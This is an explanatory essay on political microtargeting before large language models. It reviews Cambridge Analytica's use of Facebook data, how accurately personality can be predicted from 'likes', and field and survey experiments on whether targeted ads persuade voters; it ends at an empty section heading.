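# Political microtargeting before large language models: Cambridge Analytica and the evidence on persuasion

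## What Cambridge Analytica claimed and what investigators found

Cambridge Analytica was a political consulting firm that worked for Republican campaigns in the United States from 2014 to 2016, including those of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump. It was the American brand of SCL, a British group of companies that had done military and political work. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said the firm could infer voters' personalities from data and fit advertising to them. In March 2018 the Guardian, the New York Times and Channel 4 reported that the firm had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to it. The firm filed for bankruptcy in May. By then many people believed it had found a way to steer elections. Researchers can test that belief by measuring whether matching ads to individual voters changed minds, and by how much more than ordinary advertising.

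Targeting means choosing which people see an existing message. Tailoring means writing or altering a message to suit a particular person or group. A campaign is targeting when it sends its one gun-rights ad only to gun owners, and tailoring when it writes a calm version for some gun owners and an alarming version for others. Microtargeting is either practice when it relies on data about individuals, usually several traits at once. Psychographic targeting is microtargeting by psychological traits, mainly personality. Psychologists usually describe personality by the Big Five, or OCEAN: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions). Each trait is a scale, and most people fall near the middle.

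The persuasive effect of a message is the difference in attitude or vote intention, in percentage points, between people who saw it and a control group who did not. A microtargeted ad can persuade people even if the targeting was a waste of money, because the campaign might have done just as well by showing everyone the single message that tests best across the whole audience. If targeted ads move support by 3 points and the best single message moves it by 2, the return to microtargeting is 1 point.

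Cambridge Analytica's reputation rested largely on persuasion. The political scientist Eitan Hersh (2018) distinguished persuasion from mobilisation in his *Written Testimony* to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Mobilisation means finding likely supporters who might stay at home and getting them to vote. Persuasion means finding people who will vote, but are undecided or prefer the other side, and changing their minds. Data help a good deal with mobilisation because public records list each voter's past turnout and, in some states, party, and later show who voted. Because the ballot is secret, campaigns can't see whether persuasion succeeded, so they have few chances to learn what works.

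People arguing about the firm have often conflated three questions that have to be answered separately: whether it misused personal data, whether campaigns used its psychological profiles, and whether the profiles changed votes.

### What Nix was selling

Nix gave the best-known version of his pitch at the Concordia Summit in September 2016. Kroll (2018) reported in Mother Jones that Nix credited the firm with turning Cruz from an obscure senator into Trump's only credible rival. Nix used gun rights as his example, which Hersh described to the Senate committee. Nix started with people who would certainly vote but whose choice the campaign could not predict. The firm's models rated them "very low in neuroticism, quite low in openness, and slightly conscientious". He then kept only those who, according to the models, would care about gun rights. The campaign therefore needed a persuasive message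 about guns that suited that personality.

Campaigns had been targeting groups such as gun-rights voters for years. Cambridge Analytica's new product was tailoring, which meant changing an ad to suit the voter's personality, for example by rewriting a gun-rights ad for people low in neuroticism.

According to BuzzFeed News' *The Truth About The Trump Data Team That People Are Freaking Out About*, Nix boasted that the firm had profiled the personality of every American adult, 220 million people. He also boasted that it had tested more than 175,000 variations of a Facebook ad, based on personality types, in one day of the Trump campaign. Gary Coby, who ran the campaign's digital advertising, called the ad-testing claim a "100% Lie".

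### From "likes" to voter files

The pitch was based on research from the University of Cambridge. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles and "likes" through an app, most of whom had taken a personality test. The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things that people had liked. They compressed the columns into 100 components and fitted a regression to predict each trait from them. Then they tested the predictions on people they had left out of the fitting.

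Kosinski and colleagues measured the accuracy of their personality predictions by the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.30 or below for the other three traits. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that the prediction accounts for, which is less than a fifth even for openness. Likes predicted party much better. Given one random Democrat and one random Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. The researchers also suggested that an insurer's ads might stress security to neurotic users and potential threats to emotionally stable ones.

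The US Federal Trade Commission described what happened next in its complaint *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019). Nix and his colleagues learned of the Cambridge research in late 2013 or early 2014 and approached the academics. They ended up working with Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge psychologist who already had a Facebook app. Facebook announced in April 2014 that new apps could no longer collect data about users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year, so Kogan's app could still collect this data. Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), which signed a contract with SCL in June 2014.

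The work then went in five steps.

1. A survey company recruited Americans over the summer of 2014 and paid them a few dollars each to answer questionnaires and let Kogan's app read their Facebook data. Some 300,000 people worldwide used the app, according to the ICO (2020), the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection in Britain.
2. The app also collected the likes, birthdays and locations of those users' friends. Facebook's own estimate is that it reached up to 87 million people.
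3. Kogan trained a model on the people who had both answered the questions and shared their likes. He then applied it to the friends, who had answered nothing. He generally wanted at least ten likes before he trusted a score.
4. GSR and SCL matched the profiles to American voter records by name, date of birth and location. About 30 million registered voters ended up with a predicted personality beside their address, age, likely party and voting frequency.
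5. SCL ran further algorithms over the combined database to score people on partisanship and other matters, and used the scores to find clusters of similar voters at whom a campaign could aim ads.

The last step is much less precise than the sales pitch implied, because each ad targets a cluster of people with similar data, not an individual.

### The misuse of data

American survey-takers saw a promise that the app would not download "your name or any other identifiable information", but it collected their Facebook IDs, permanent numbers that link directly to their profiles. The FTC said that Kogan, Nix and the firm added the promise after half of the participants had refused to share their data. The participants' Facebook friends, who made up nearly all of the people whose data was collected, did not interact with the app.

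The ICO fined Facebook £500,000. In October 2026, a judge ordered Facebook's parent company, Meta, to pay New Mexico $25 billion after a jury found it liable for deceiving users about privacy and content moderation (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for violating consumer protection laws*, 2026). Meta is appealing. These cases depended on what companies told people about their data, and nobody had to prove that an ad changed a vote. Briant (2026) criticizes this gap in *Meta's $25B Fine Left Out Accountability for Harm From the Cambridge Analytica Data Privacy Scandal*, arguing that Meta has largely escaped accountability for the political exploitation of the data.

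The ICO concluded that, contrary to a widespread belief, Kogan's data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum, because the records he passed to SCL were those of American voters. Cambridge Analytica did limited work for the Leave.EU campaign, but with the UK Independence Party's membership data. SCL and GSR seem to have planned to profile British voters in 2014 but then dropped the idea.

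### Whether campaigns used the profiles

The best evidence comes from the ICO, whose investigators examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents as they tried to reconstruct SCL's methods. They found that SCL's analysts had downloaded free, standard machine-learning libraries, tried the models that came with them and kept whichever predicted best, which is common practice in data science. The models had some success with people whose data had been used to train them, but the Commissioner wrote that their accuracy on new people was "likely much lower". Internal messages showed that staff also doubted the reliability of the processing and what their bosses were telling the public.

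SCL's marketing promised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million adults, which the ICO thought may have been an exaggeration. In the ICO's incomplete inventory of the firm's data from September 2015, voter files supplied about 50 data points for each of 160 million people, and one set of consumer data supplied about 500 more. Another consumer file had 3,000 for each of 100 million people. For each of 30 million people, Facebook likes added 570 and personality inventories added 10. A voter who appeared in every one of these files would have had about 4,100 data points, including the 10 from personality inventories. A voter who appeared only in the voter files and the smaller consumer set would have had about 550, with no personality data.

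Cambridge Analytica seems to have used its profiles to target ads at voters at least once. MIT Technology Review described ads that the firm helped make for the campaign of Thom Tillis, a Republican Senate candidate. People the firm had classed as agreeable saw a grinning picture, those classed as conscientious saw a hard hat, and those classed as neurotic saw a soldier.

BuzzFeed News interviewed 13 former employees, campaign staff and executives at other Republican consultancies, whose accounts suggested, however, that the Trump campaign had not used the psychological approach at all. One former campaign staffer recalled that the firm became "very hesitant" whenever anyone proposed to test it. Some of these people were competitors, and all of them spoke anonymously, but the firm itself also said it had not gone deeply into psychographics for Trump because it "simply did not have the time".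 Its executives had already admitted to the New York Times that they did not use the techniques in that campaign, as Morris (2018) recalled in *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Quite What It Claimed to Be*.

The ICO did, however, recover evidence suggesting that SCL had used similar models, built on predicted personality traits and other measures, with data from the Republican National Committee. It also suspected that some of Kogan's data, or models derived from it, had informed advertising in the 2016 presidential race, but it could not determine from the digital evidence which of his data, if any, was used in which part of a campaign.

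These accounts are at least partly compatible. The media scholar Matthew Hindman asked Kogan by email how his model worked and reported the answer in The Conversation's *How Cambridge Analytica's Facebook targeting model really worked*. A model of this type finds groups of people who like the same things and then estimates their personality, party, age, sex and education together. A firm could truthfully describe the same list as voters low in openness and high in neuroticism, or as older, less educated Republican men. In that case, "we used personality profiles" and "we did ordinary demographic targeting" may both describe the same ads. The real test is whether the personality scores added any information beyond age, sex and party.

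### Whether the profiles changed votes

Kogan himself later said that his personality scores were inaccurate. In an email to colleagues in March 2018, which The Outline published in *Read the full Kogan email*, he put the correlation between his predicted scores and real ones at about 0.3 for all five traits. He wrote that the scores he delivered were six times more likely to get all of a person's traits wrong than to get them all right. As Hindman pointed out, Kogan had an obvious motive to play down his part, but a correlation of 0.3 is believable. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues that found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for predictions from social media.

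Kogan also said that his scores were worse than useless. He was right that their error was larger than if he had assumed everyone was average. A weak model places nearly everyone close to the average, so he spread the scores out to make them look realistic. If the true scores have a variance of 1, guessing the average for everyone gives a mean squared error of 1. Predictions spread out to the same variance, with correlation *r* to the true scores, give an error of 2 − 2*r*, which is 1.4 when *r* is 0.3. But the scores could still help a campaign, which needs to know who is likely to be higher on a trait than other people, not their exact scores. Spreading the scores out didn't change that ranking, which was poor but better than chance.

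An invented example gives a sense of how poor. Take 10,000 voters and call the 2,000 with the highest neuroticism "highly neurotic". A model with a correlation of 0.3 flags the 2,000 people whom it rates highest. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the result is roughly this:

| Invented numbers | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly neurotic | 660 | 1,340 | 2,000 |
| Everyone else | 1,340 | 6,660 | 8,000 |
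| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Two out of three people on the list are false positives, but the model still does better than chance, since a random list would have contained only 400 highly neurotic voters. Suppose that an anxious ad wins 2 points more support than the best single message among highly neurotic voters, and 1 point less among everyone else. Across the 2,000 recipients, the campaign gains about 13 supporters and loses about 13. If the ad had done as well as the single message among everyone else, the campaign would have gained two-thirds of a point overall. A weak predictor can therefore help a campaign, provided that mistargeting (showing people a message meant for a group they do not belong to) does little harm.

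In May 2018, the Senate Judiciary Committee heard both sides of the argument over whether profiling works. Christopher Wylie, a whistleblower who was Cambridge Analytica's research director from mid-2013 to late 2014, said in his *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the firm looked for "mental and emotional vulnerabilities" in narrow groups of Americans, then targeted them with information that would bring out neuroticism, paranoia and racial bias. He said that anyone who claimed profiling does not work was contradicting "copious amounts of peer-reviewed literature", and added that Facebook had applied for a patent on inferring users' personalities.

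Wylie is a strong witness to what the firm intended but a weaker one on its results, since he left before the 2016 campaigns and, by his own account, never worked directly on any of its American campaigns. In citing the literature, he also conflates the claim that likes predict traits with the claim that ads fitted to those traits persuade better. Papers like that of Kosinski and colleagues established only the first, and whether such ads persuade better in an election is a further question. Kosinski, who never worked for the firm, later made the second claim himself, telling Stanford Graduate School of Business that psychological targeting is "effective as a tool of digital mass persuasion". The main support for that is a set of Facebook ad studies by Matz and colleagues, which advertised consumer products.

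Hersh doubted nearly every step of the firm's claimed method. Nix had defined persuadable voters as people who would vote but whose choice the campaign did not know. Many campaigns use this definition, but according to Hersh it bears almost no relation to who can be persuaded, since a voter whose opinion is unknown to the campaign may still hold it firmly. Persuadability also varies with the message, the messenger and the day, and when an ad does persuade, the effect fades quickly. He expected trait predictions to be full of errors, and his experiments with Brian Schaffner suggested that voters punish candidates for mistargeted messages. He did not consider Trump's victory evidence of the firm's influence, because too much else was going on in 2016.

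Hersh's argument about errors relies on a comparison that is weaker than the rest. He said that campaign models that guess which voters are Black or Hispanic are wrong 25–30% of the time, and that personality must be harder to guess than race. But the models he had studied used information such as names and addresses. Kosinski and colleagues could tell Black from white Americans in 95% of cases using likes, so Facebook data were more informative than the data in those models. Hersh partly acknowledged this, saying such data could improve mobilisation, notably in states that do not record party on the voter register. His conclusion about personality still holds, because the correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 come from likes.

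Hersh called his own scepticism highly uncertain because outsiders had no full account of the strategies Cambridge Analytica had used or of how much Facebook data third parties had used, and nobody could be certain how effective any of it had been. He asked that independent researchers get access to Facebook's records of which ads each user had seen, so that they could measure the effects on those users over time. He added that either Cambridge Analytica or Facebook could have shown by experiment that the targeting worked, but as far as he knew, neither had published such an experiment.

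## Evidence from ads shown to real audiences

Hersh wanted a field experiment, in which researchers choose at random who can see a real ad, then compare those people with others who cannot. People come across the ads while scrolling as usual, and researchers can measure actions, such as buying a product or voting.

Persuasion is hard to measure with ads shown to real audiences. Because the ballot is secret, researchers must either survey voters or randomly assign whole precincts to see the ads or not, then compare vote counts. Facebook adds another difficulty, because advertisers do not fully control who sees an ad. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. Each time a user is due to see an ad, Facebook holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. An ad's chance of winning depends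 on the advertiser's bid and on a prediction of how likely the user is to click, buy or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Two versions of an ad with the same target audience can therefore reach different kinds of people.

### Ads matched to personality

Kosinski's claim that psychological targeting works rests on three Facebook campaigns, which Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. The campaigns advertised consumer products, which the researchers considered relatively uncontroversial ethically.

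Facebook let advertisers target people by their likes but not by their personality. The researchers had a database of users who had taken a personality test, and they used it to find likes that went with high or low scores on a trait. Liking "Stargate" counted as a sign of introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" as a sign of extraversion. A single like was enough to put someone in an audience. The method was crude, because people with the "introverted" likes were, on average, only 0.2 standard deviations less extraverted than other users.

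The first campaign ran for a week and advertised a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five ads for introverts and five for extraverts, and the researchers aimed each set at both groups. The ads reached 3.1 million people and brought 10,346 clicks and 390 purchases. Matching the ads to women's presumed personality made no difference to clicks, and 0.33% of people clicked either way. But women who saw matched ads were 54% more likely to buy. About 15 in every 100,000 bought something, compared with 10 in every 100,000 who saw mismatched ads.

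The second campaign advertised a crossword app to Americans, with one ad for people high in openness and another for people low in it. It reached 84,176 people, of whom 1,130 clicked and 500 installed the app. Matching the ad to the person's openness raised the click rate from 1.11% to 1.52% and the install rate from 0.51% to 0.66%, relative gains of just under 40% and about 30%.

The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to 534,250 people who liked similar games and were rather introverted as a group. The company's usual text promised "intense action". The researchers' version offered a way to wind down after a hard day, and it raised installs from 0.32% to 0.37%. It may simply have been a better ad, although further analyses by Matz and colleagues suggested that this was not the whole explanation.

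The large percentages in the first two campaigns come from comparing matched ads with mismatched ones. The published counts also allow a rough comparison with the best single message:

| Purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached | Matched ad | Mismatched ad |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty retailer, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
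| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

The crossword ad written for people low in openness did at least as well as the other ad with both audiences, so the company would have lost nothing by showing it to everyone. For the retailer, the introvert ads did better overall. If shown to equal numbers of introverts and extraverts, they would have led about 13.6 people in 100,000 to buy, compared with 15.1 for ads matched to personality. Microtargeting would therefore have brought in 11% more buyers, but with so few purchases the difference could be chance.

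### The objection about delivery

In a 2018 letter, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook's delivery system, rather than random assignment, had determined who saw each ad. If the system sent the extravert ads to extraverts who shop a lot because it predicted the ads would do well with them, those ads would sell more to extraverts even if their wording and pictures persuaded nobody.

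In their *Reply to Eckles et al.* (2018), Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but argued that the algorithms were unlikely to explain these results. The original paper had already adjusted for age in the first campaign and for age and gender in the second, and the effect remained. The sales pattern also gives their argument some support. An ad that sold better only because it reached keener shoppers should do so among introverts and extraverts alike, but each set of the retailer's ads did better with the audience it was written for. However, Facebook predicts how each person will respond, so its system could have found keener shoppers for each set in the matching audience.

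Later evidence shows that the problem the critics identified is common. Burtch and colleagues, who include Gordon and several Meta employees, examined 181,890 tests from 2025 in which advertisers compared versions of a campaign. They checked whether the versions reached similar people, using 14 facts such as age and gender and 72 numbers that Facebook uses to summarise a user's behaviour. In 22% of these comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. The figure was only 0.16% in 3,204 tests that compared an ad with no ad. In those tests, Facebook runs the same auction for everyone and removes the ad at the last moment for the control group, which keeps the groups comparable.

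None of this shows how uneven the audiences were in the campaigns of Matz and colleagues, which ran years earlier. Their matched ads sold more than their mismatched ones, but the exchange did not settle how much of the difference came from the ads and how much from the people who saw them. An advertiser may not care, since Facebook will choose the audience next time too. But the distinction matters to anyone concluding that fitting a message to a personality makes it more persuasive.

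The type of product advertised also limits what these results can show about elections. For the retailer, five extra sales per 100,000 people were worthwhile because each sale after a matched ad cost only about £8 in advertising. But buying a lipstick on impulse is very different from changing sides in a presidential election, where most voters already support a party and have been hearing about both candidates for months.

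### Persuasion in general elections

Campaigns that contact people shortly before a general election usually fail to change their votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) analysed 40 existing field experiments and nine of their own. In the existing experiments, ads, letters, calls and visits in the last two months of a general election moved votes by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman also found no effect on election-day choices in nearly all of their own experiments, which tested doorstep conversations. Most of these campaigns had picked the voters they wanted to reach, so the average already includes any benefit from ordinary targeting.

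Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the autumn, voters have heard the arguments they care to remember, and most of them choose by party label. The exceptions they found fit this explanation. Campaigns moved votes by about 3 points in ballot measures, where voters choose a policy without party labels. The average effect in primaries was 4.5 points, though with a very wide margin of error. Contact more than two months before a general election seemed to have an effect of about 2 points when researchers measured opinions immediately, but the effect was gone when they measured again later.

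Campaigns could also do better by finding the right voters. Working America, the canvassing organisation behind the nine new experiments, ran trials early in the 2016 campaign to learn which groups its canvassers were persuading, then concentrated on those groups. Kalla and Broockman reported in a summary of the research that in one state this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, past experience and intuition. Working America achieved this large gain by trying its message on voters and measuring the result, which is expensive and finds persuadable groups only in some elections. The groups were hard to predict beforehand, so a firm working from profiles alone would probably have missed them.

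The analysis provides much less evidence about online advertising. Only two of its estimates from the last two months of a general election came from online ads, and their margins of error were about 4 and 6 points.

### Digital campaigns in 2020

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested an entire campaign, addressing a common criticism of field experiments that one letter or ad has too small an effect to detect. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It targeted voters whom its models rated as persuadable and who were likely to know or care less about politics. Before the ads ran, it randomly chose a group of voters who would not receive them. Because it made this assignment from the voter rolls, how Facebook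 delivered the ads could not bias the comparison.

Voters in the treatment group saw an average of 754 ads each. Their turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower than the control group's, a difference indistinguishable from zero. But compared with the control group, turnout was 0.4 points higher among voters modelled as leaning towards Biden and 0.3 points lower among those modelled as leaning towards Trump.

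The average effect on turnout can therefore be small even when the effects on each side matter. For 100,000 people leaning toward Biden and 100,000 leaning toward Trump, the estimates imply 400 more voters in the first group and 300 fewer in the second. Total turnout rises by only 100, but if everyone votes the way they lean, the margin shifts by 700 votes toward Biden.

The evidence for these opposite effects is fairly weak. If the ads had affected both groups equally, a gap this large would still turn up about 4% of the time. Aggarwal and colleagues had planned to compare registered Democrats with registered Republicans, but party registration was missing for 72% of the voters, so they used the modelled scores as well. They also couldn't tell whether anyone had switched candidates, since they had no data on vote choice.

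For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta to remove political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users during the six weeks before the 2020 election, and asked people how they had voted. The trial had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of Trump or any of the other main outcomes, either overall or among Democrats and Republicans separately.

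For one group of Facebook users, researchers removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data about individuals, such as lists of names. These ads made up most of the presidential advertising. Removing them seemed to raise the vote for Trump slightly, but the result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, and removing all political ads had no such effect.

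These ads were a poor test of persuasion because only 26% of the presidential ads that the Facebook control group saw tried to persuade, while 46% asked for donations. Campaigns showed most of these ads to their own supporters. The trial ruled out that removing all political ads changed Trump's margin over Biden by more than 2.7 points, but a smaller effect could still decide a close state. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers estimated that $1,000 of extra advertising won a party at most 30 net votes. Online ads are cheap enough that a party might still find them worth buying.

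### The vote-suppression ads of 2016

The strongest recent claim that targeted ads affected an election comes from *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026), a study of ads that discouraged people from voting. About 13,500 Americans installed a tool that recorded the ads on their screens during the six weeks before the 2016 election, and 10,441 completed a survey. The researchers later matched participants to state voting records.

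Researchers found 59,771 vote-suppression ads, all from sponsors who had not reported their campaigns to the authorities. Some called for an election boycott or gave false instructions about voting. Others promoted third-party candidates or attacked a candidate while appearing to come from the candidate's own side. A Russian operation posing as a Black American group aimed one boycott ad at people interested in Martin Luther King and Malcolm X. Non-white voters who lived in majority-minority counties in closely contested states saw more of these ads than other people did.

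Nobody had assigned the ads at random, so Kim and colleagues used entropy balancing, which gives more weight to some of the people who did not see the ads and less to others until the group resembles those who did. For example, if 30% of the exposed people live in contested states but only 20% of the unexposed do, unexposed people from those states count for more. The researchers balanced the groups on 35 characteristics, including race, income, party, candidate preference and past voting. After this adjustment, turnout was 65.89% among people who had seen a suppression ad and 67.75% among those who had not, a gap of 1.86 percentage points.

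Kim and colleagues argue that users did not select themselves into seeing the ads, because an ad appears only to people someone has targeted. But targeting is also a form of selection. If Facebook sent cynical ads to people who were already fed up with politics, those people might have stayed home anyway, and balancing 35 characteristics would remove the problem only if they captured that disaffection. *Close Enough?* (2023), by Gordon and colleagues, used 663 of Facebook's own experiments to test whether statistical adjustment could replace random assignment. Neither of the two methods they tried performed well, even with more than 5,000 characteristics. Past voting predicts future voting well, so Kim's team may have had better information for their purpose, with far fewer variables. They also reported that their results held up in a placebo test using turnout in 2012, which the 2016 ads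 could not have affected.

Other checks gave the finding less support. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared exposed people only with those who had seen other political ads, or only with those who had seen no political ads. The researchers also had to estimate turnout for some participants, because a person missing from the voting records may not have voted or may not have been matched to their record.

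The estimates for small groups are much larger. Among non-white voters in minority-majority counties of contested states, turnout was 17.3 points lower for those exposed to the ads. That exceeds the roughly 12-point gap between white and non-white turnout in 2016, and it is hard to believe that Facebook ads alone had so large an effect. Kim and colleagues are right that an average over the whole population can miss harm to a targeted minority. But estimates for small groups are noisy, and the voters advertisers target are the most likely to differ from everyone else in ways that a survey does not record.

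Even if the ads kept people at home, that would not show that personality targeting changes minds. The sponsors seem to have chosen audiences by race, location and interests, and Kim's team did not test whether matching an ad to someone's personality made it more effective. A voter can also stay at home without thinking better of the other candidate. To measure how much microtargeting adds, researchers would have to assign several political messages at random, record each person's traits and opinions, and compare matched messages with the best single message. Tappin and colleagues later did this in surveys.

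## Survey experiments that match messages to voters

In a survey experiment, researchers show an ad to randomly chosen participants and then ask everyone the same questions about a policy or candidate. Because the researchers decide who sees the ad, Facebook's delivery system cannot distort the comparison. Researchers can also ask people about their traits instead of guessing them from likes. But participants are paid to watch the ad, and they answer right after seeing it, whereas a voter scrolling on a phone may ignore the ad or forget it by election day.

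Microtargeting can work better than the best single message only if people differ in which message persuades them most. Suppose a campaign has one ad about wages and one about pensions, and half its audience is young and half is old. The invented numbers below are persuasive effects in percentage points.

| Invented numbers | Wages ad | Pensions ad |
|---|---|---|
| Younger voters | 4 | 1 |
| Older voters | 2 | 3 |
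| Everyone | 3 | 2 |

Showing each voter a random ad gains 2.5 points on average. The wages ad, the best single message, gains 3 points. Matching the ads to age gains 4 points among the young and 3 among the old, or 3.5 on average. Microtargeting therefore gains half a point more than the best single message, 1 point more than a random ad, and 2 points more than mismatched ads, which gain 1.5. A researcher can make matching look four times as valuable by comparing it with mismatched ads instead of the best single message.

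Now suppose the pensions ad moves older voters by only 1 point. The wages ad is then better for both groups, so matching does no better than showing it to everyone. Younger voters still respond to it twice as strongly as older voters, but that doesn't help a campaign choose between the two ads. Matched ads would still beat random ones by a point, but only because the wages ad is better.

### Whether voters differ, and what mistakes cost

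Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found little variation in ad effects for microtargeting to exploit. They ran 59 experiments on 49 presidential ads over eight months of the 2016 campaign. The ads had a small effect on opinions of the candidates and no statistically significant effect on vote choice, according to a summary by the Climate Advocacy Lab. The researchers concluded that effectiveness "does not vary greatly from person to person or from advertisement to advertisement". Jacobs-Harukawa, in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, objects that they compared viewers by only one personal trait, party, so they could have missed differences that depend on age, ideology or a combination of traits.

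Zarouali and colleagues (2020) had more success matching ads to personality. They used an algorithm to label participants as introverts or extraverts and showed them political ads designed for one type or the other. Jacobs-Harukawa reports that the ads had a stronger effect when they matched the label. The study applies the idea behind the Facebook studies by Matz and colleagues to politics, but it again compares matched ads with mismatched ones, not with the best single message.

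Experiments on language show more clearly that voters can respond to the same ad in opposite ways. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) describes experiments by Flores and Coppock in which Spanish-language ads won more support than identical English ones among bilingual people, but lost support among people who spoke only English. A campaign would gain from such an ad if it had an accurate list of bilingual voters, but could lose support if the list were wrong.

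Sending voters the wrong ad can erase the benefit of targeting even when it offends nobody. If the campaign in the invented example sends a quarter of each age group the wrong ad, its average effect falls from 3.5 points to 3, the same as if it had shown everyone the wages ad.

Mistargeting can also provoke resentment. *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013) concluded that voters outside the targeted group penalise a candidate enough to cancel the gains from targeting. Their earlier working paper, *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (2011), describes an experiment with 2,500 Americans in October 2010. Participants read about a congressional candidate named Williams, a Democrat in half the descriptions and a Republican in the rest, who vowed to work hard for the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. They rated how likely they were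 to vote for him from 0 to 100.

Williams scored about 50 when he appealed to the middle class and usually about 30 when he appealed to a narrower group. When he courted religious conservatives, he scored 40.5 as a Republican and 23.4 as a Democrat making the same promise. Among the narrower groups, only born-again Christians clearly preferred the promise aimed at them, and only when it came from a Republican.

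The penalty is well supported, but the evidence that targeted groups were unmoved is weaker. Latinos and union members each made up about 7% of the sample. That is roughly 175 people per group, or 22 for each of the eight versions of Williams. About a third of all participants answered "not sure", and the analysis excluded them. Williams also named the group he was courting. Druckman points out that a backlash is less likely when an ad suits a group without mentioning it.

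### The experiment by Tappin and colleagues

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) compared ads chosen in this less conspicuous way with the best single message. They ran their experiments online in two phases in 2022.

The first phase had more than 23,000 participants and covered two policies: the US Citizenship Act of 2021, a bill that would have let many unauthorised immigrants become citizens, and universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whatever their earnings. A control group received only basic information about the policy. Everyone else also watched one randomly assigned video ad meant to change their opinion of it. There were 26 messages, which used approaches such as appealing to values or citing experts.

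The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on the results to predict how strongly each video would persuade a given kind of person, based on traits such as age, gender, party and moral values. Because they had assigned the videos at random, they could compare similar people who had seen different ones. They then matched each kind of person with the video that the model predicted would be most persuasive. Since the videos were already finished, this was targeting rather than tailoring.

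They needed new participants to test these choices, because a message picked as the best of many tends to have won partly by luck. Even if all 26 messages were equally good, one would score highest in the first phase. Luck has an even larger effect on which message wins within a small group, because fewer people saw each video.

The second phase therefore recruited more than 5,000 other people and assigned them to four conditions:

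- a control group, which received only the basic information;
- a group that saw the best single message from the first phase;
- a group that saw a message picked at random;
- a group that saw the message the model had matched to their traits.

Within the matched condition, the researchers varied how many traits the model used, from one to four.

Matched messages were about 70% more persuasive than the best single message, on average across the two policies. Druckman adds that they were about 200% more persuasive than a message picked without testing, or three times as effective. By these ratios, if an untested message moved opinion by 1 point, the best single message would move it by about 1.8 points and a matched one by 3. Testing alone would account for about two-fifths of the improvement, and matching for the rest.

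The 70% is a ratio, so its practical value depends on the effect it multiplies. If a campaign's best single message moves opinion by 1 point, it would gain another 0.7 of a point from matching. If that message moves opinion by 5 points, the gain would be 3.5. Ratios of small effects are also sensitive to error. Suppose a matched message moves opinion by 3.4 points and the best single one by 2, an advantage of 70%. The advantage would be 127% if the single message's true effect were 1.5 points, and 36% if it were 2.5.

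### One trait was enough

Matching messages to voters on a single trait, such as party, persuaded people as well as matching on several. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," but the article's headline was "Microtargeting works, just not the way people think". Rand was using "microtargeting" to mean matching on many traits at once, which is how Cambridge Analytica had sold it.

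This result has at least two possible explanations. One is that traits overlap, so if a model already uses the fact that someone is a Republican, adding that they are conservative improves its predictions little. The other is that there may have been too little data to find finer differences. If 23,000 people are spread evenly over 26 messages, each message has fewer than 900 people. Four yes-or-no traits divide them into 16 types, with about 55 people of each type per message. A model can use data from some types to improve its estimates for others, but a real preference would still be hard to distinguish from noise. A campaign with far more data might gain something from using a second or third trait, though it would have to pay for the testing.

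The advantage also varied substantially between the two policies, so the 70% average is a poor forecast of the advantage for a third policy. Two policies are too few to show what makes an issue suitable for targeting. Chloe Wittenberg, another of the researchers, told MIT News that it was important to understand "not just whether microtargeting is effective, but also when".

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the model to choose which issue to raise with each person, rather than which argument to make on one issue. A campaign might do this to talk to some voters about health care and others about crime. The advantage of matching was smaller here, and in Druckman's account matched messages did no better than the best single message. This matters for Nix's pitch because his gun-rights example began by selecting voters for whom guns would be the right issue.

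### Why the returns are only "potential"

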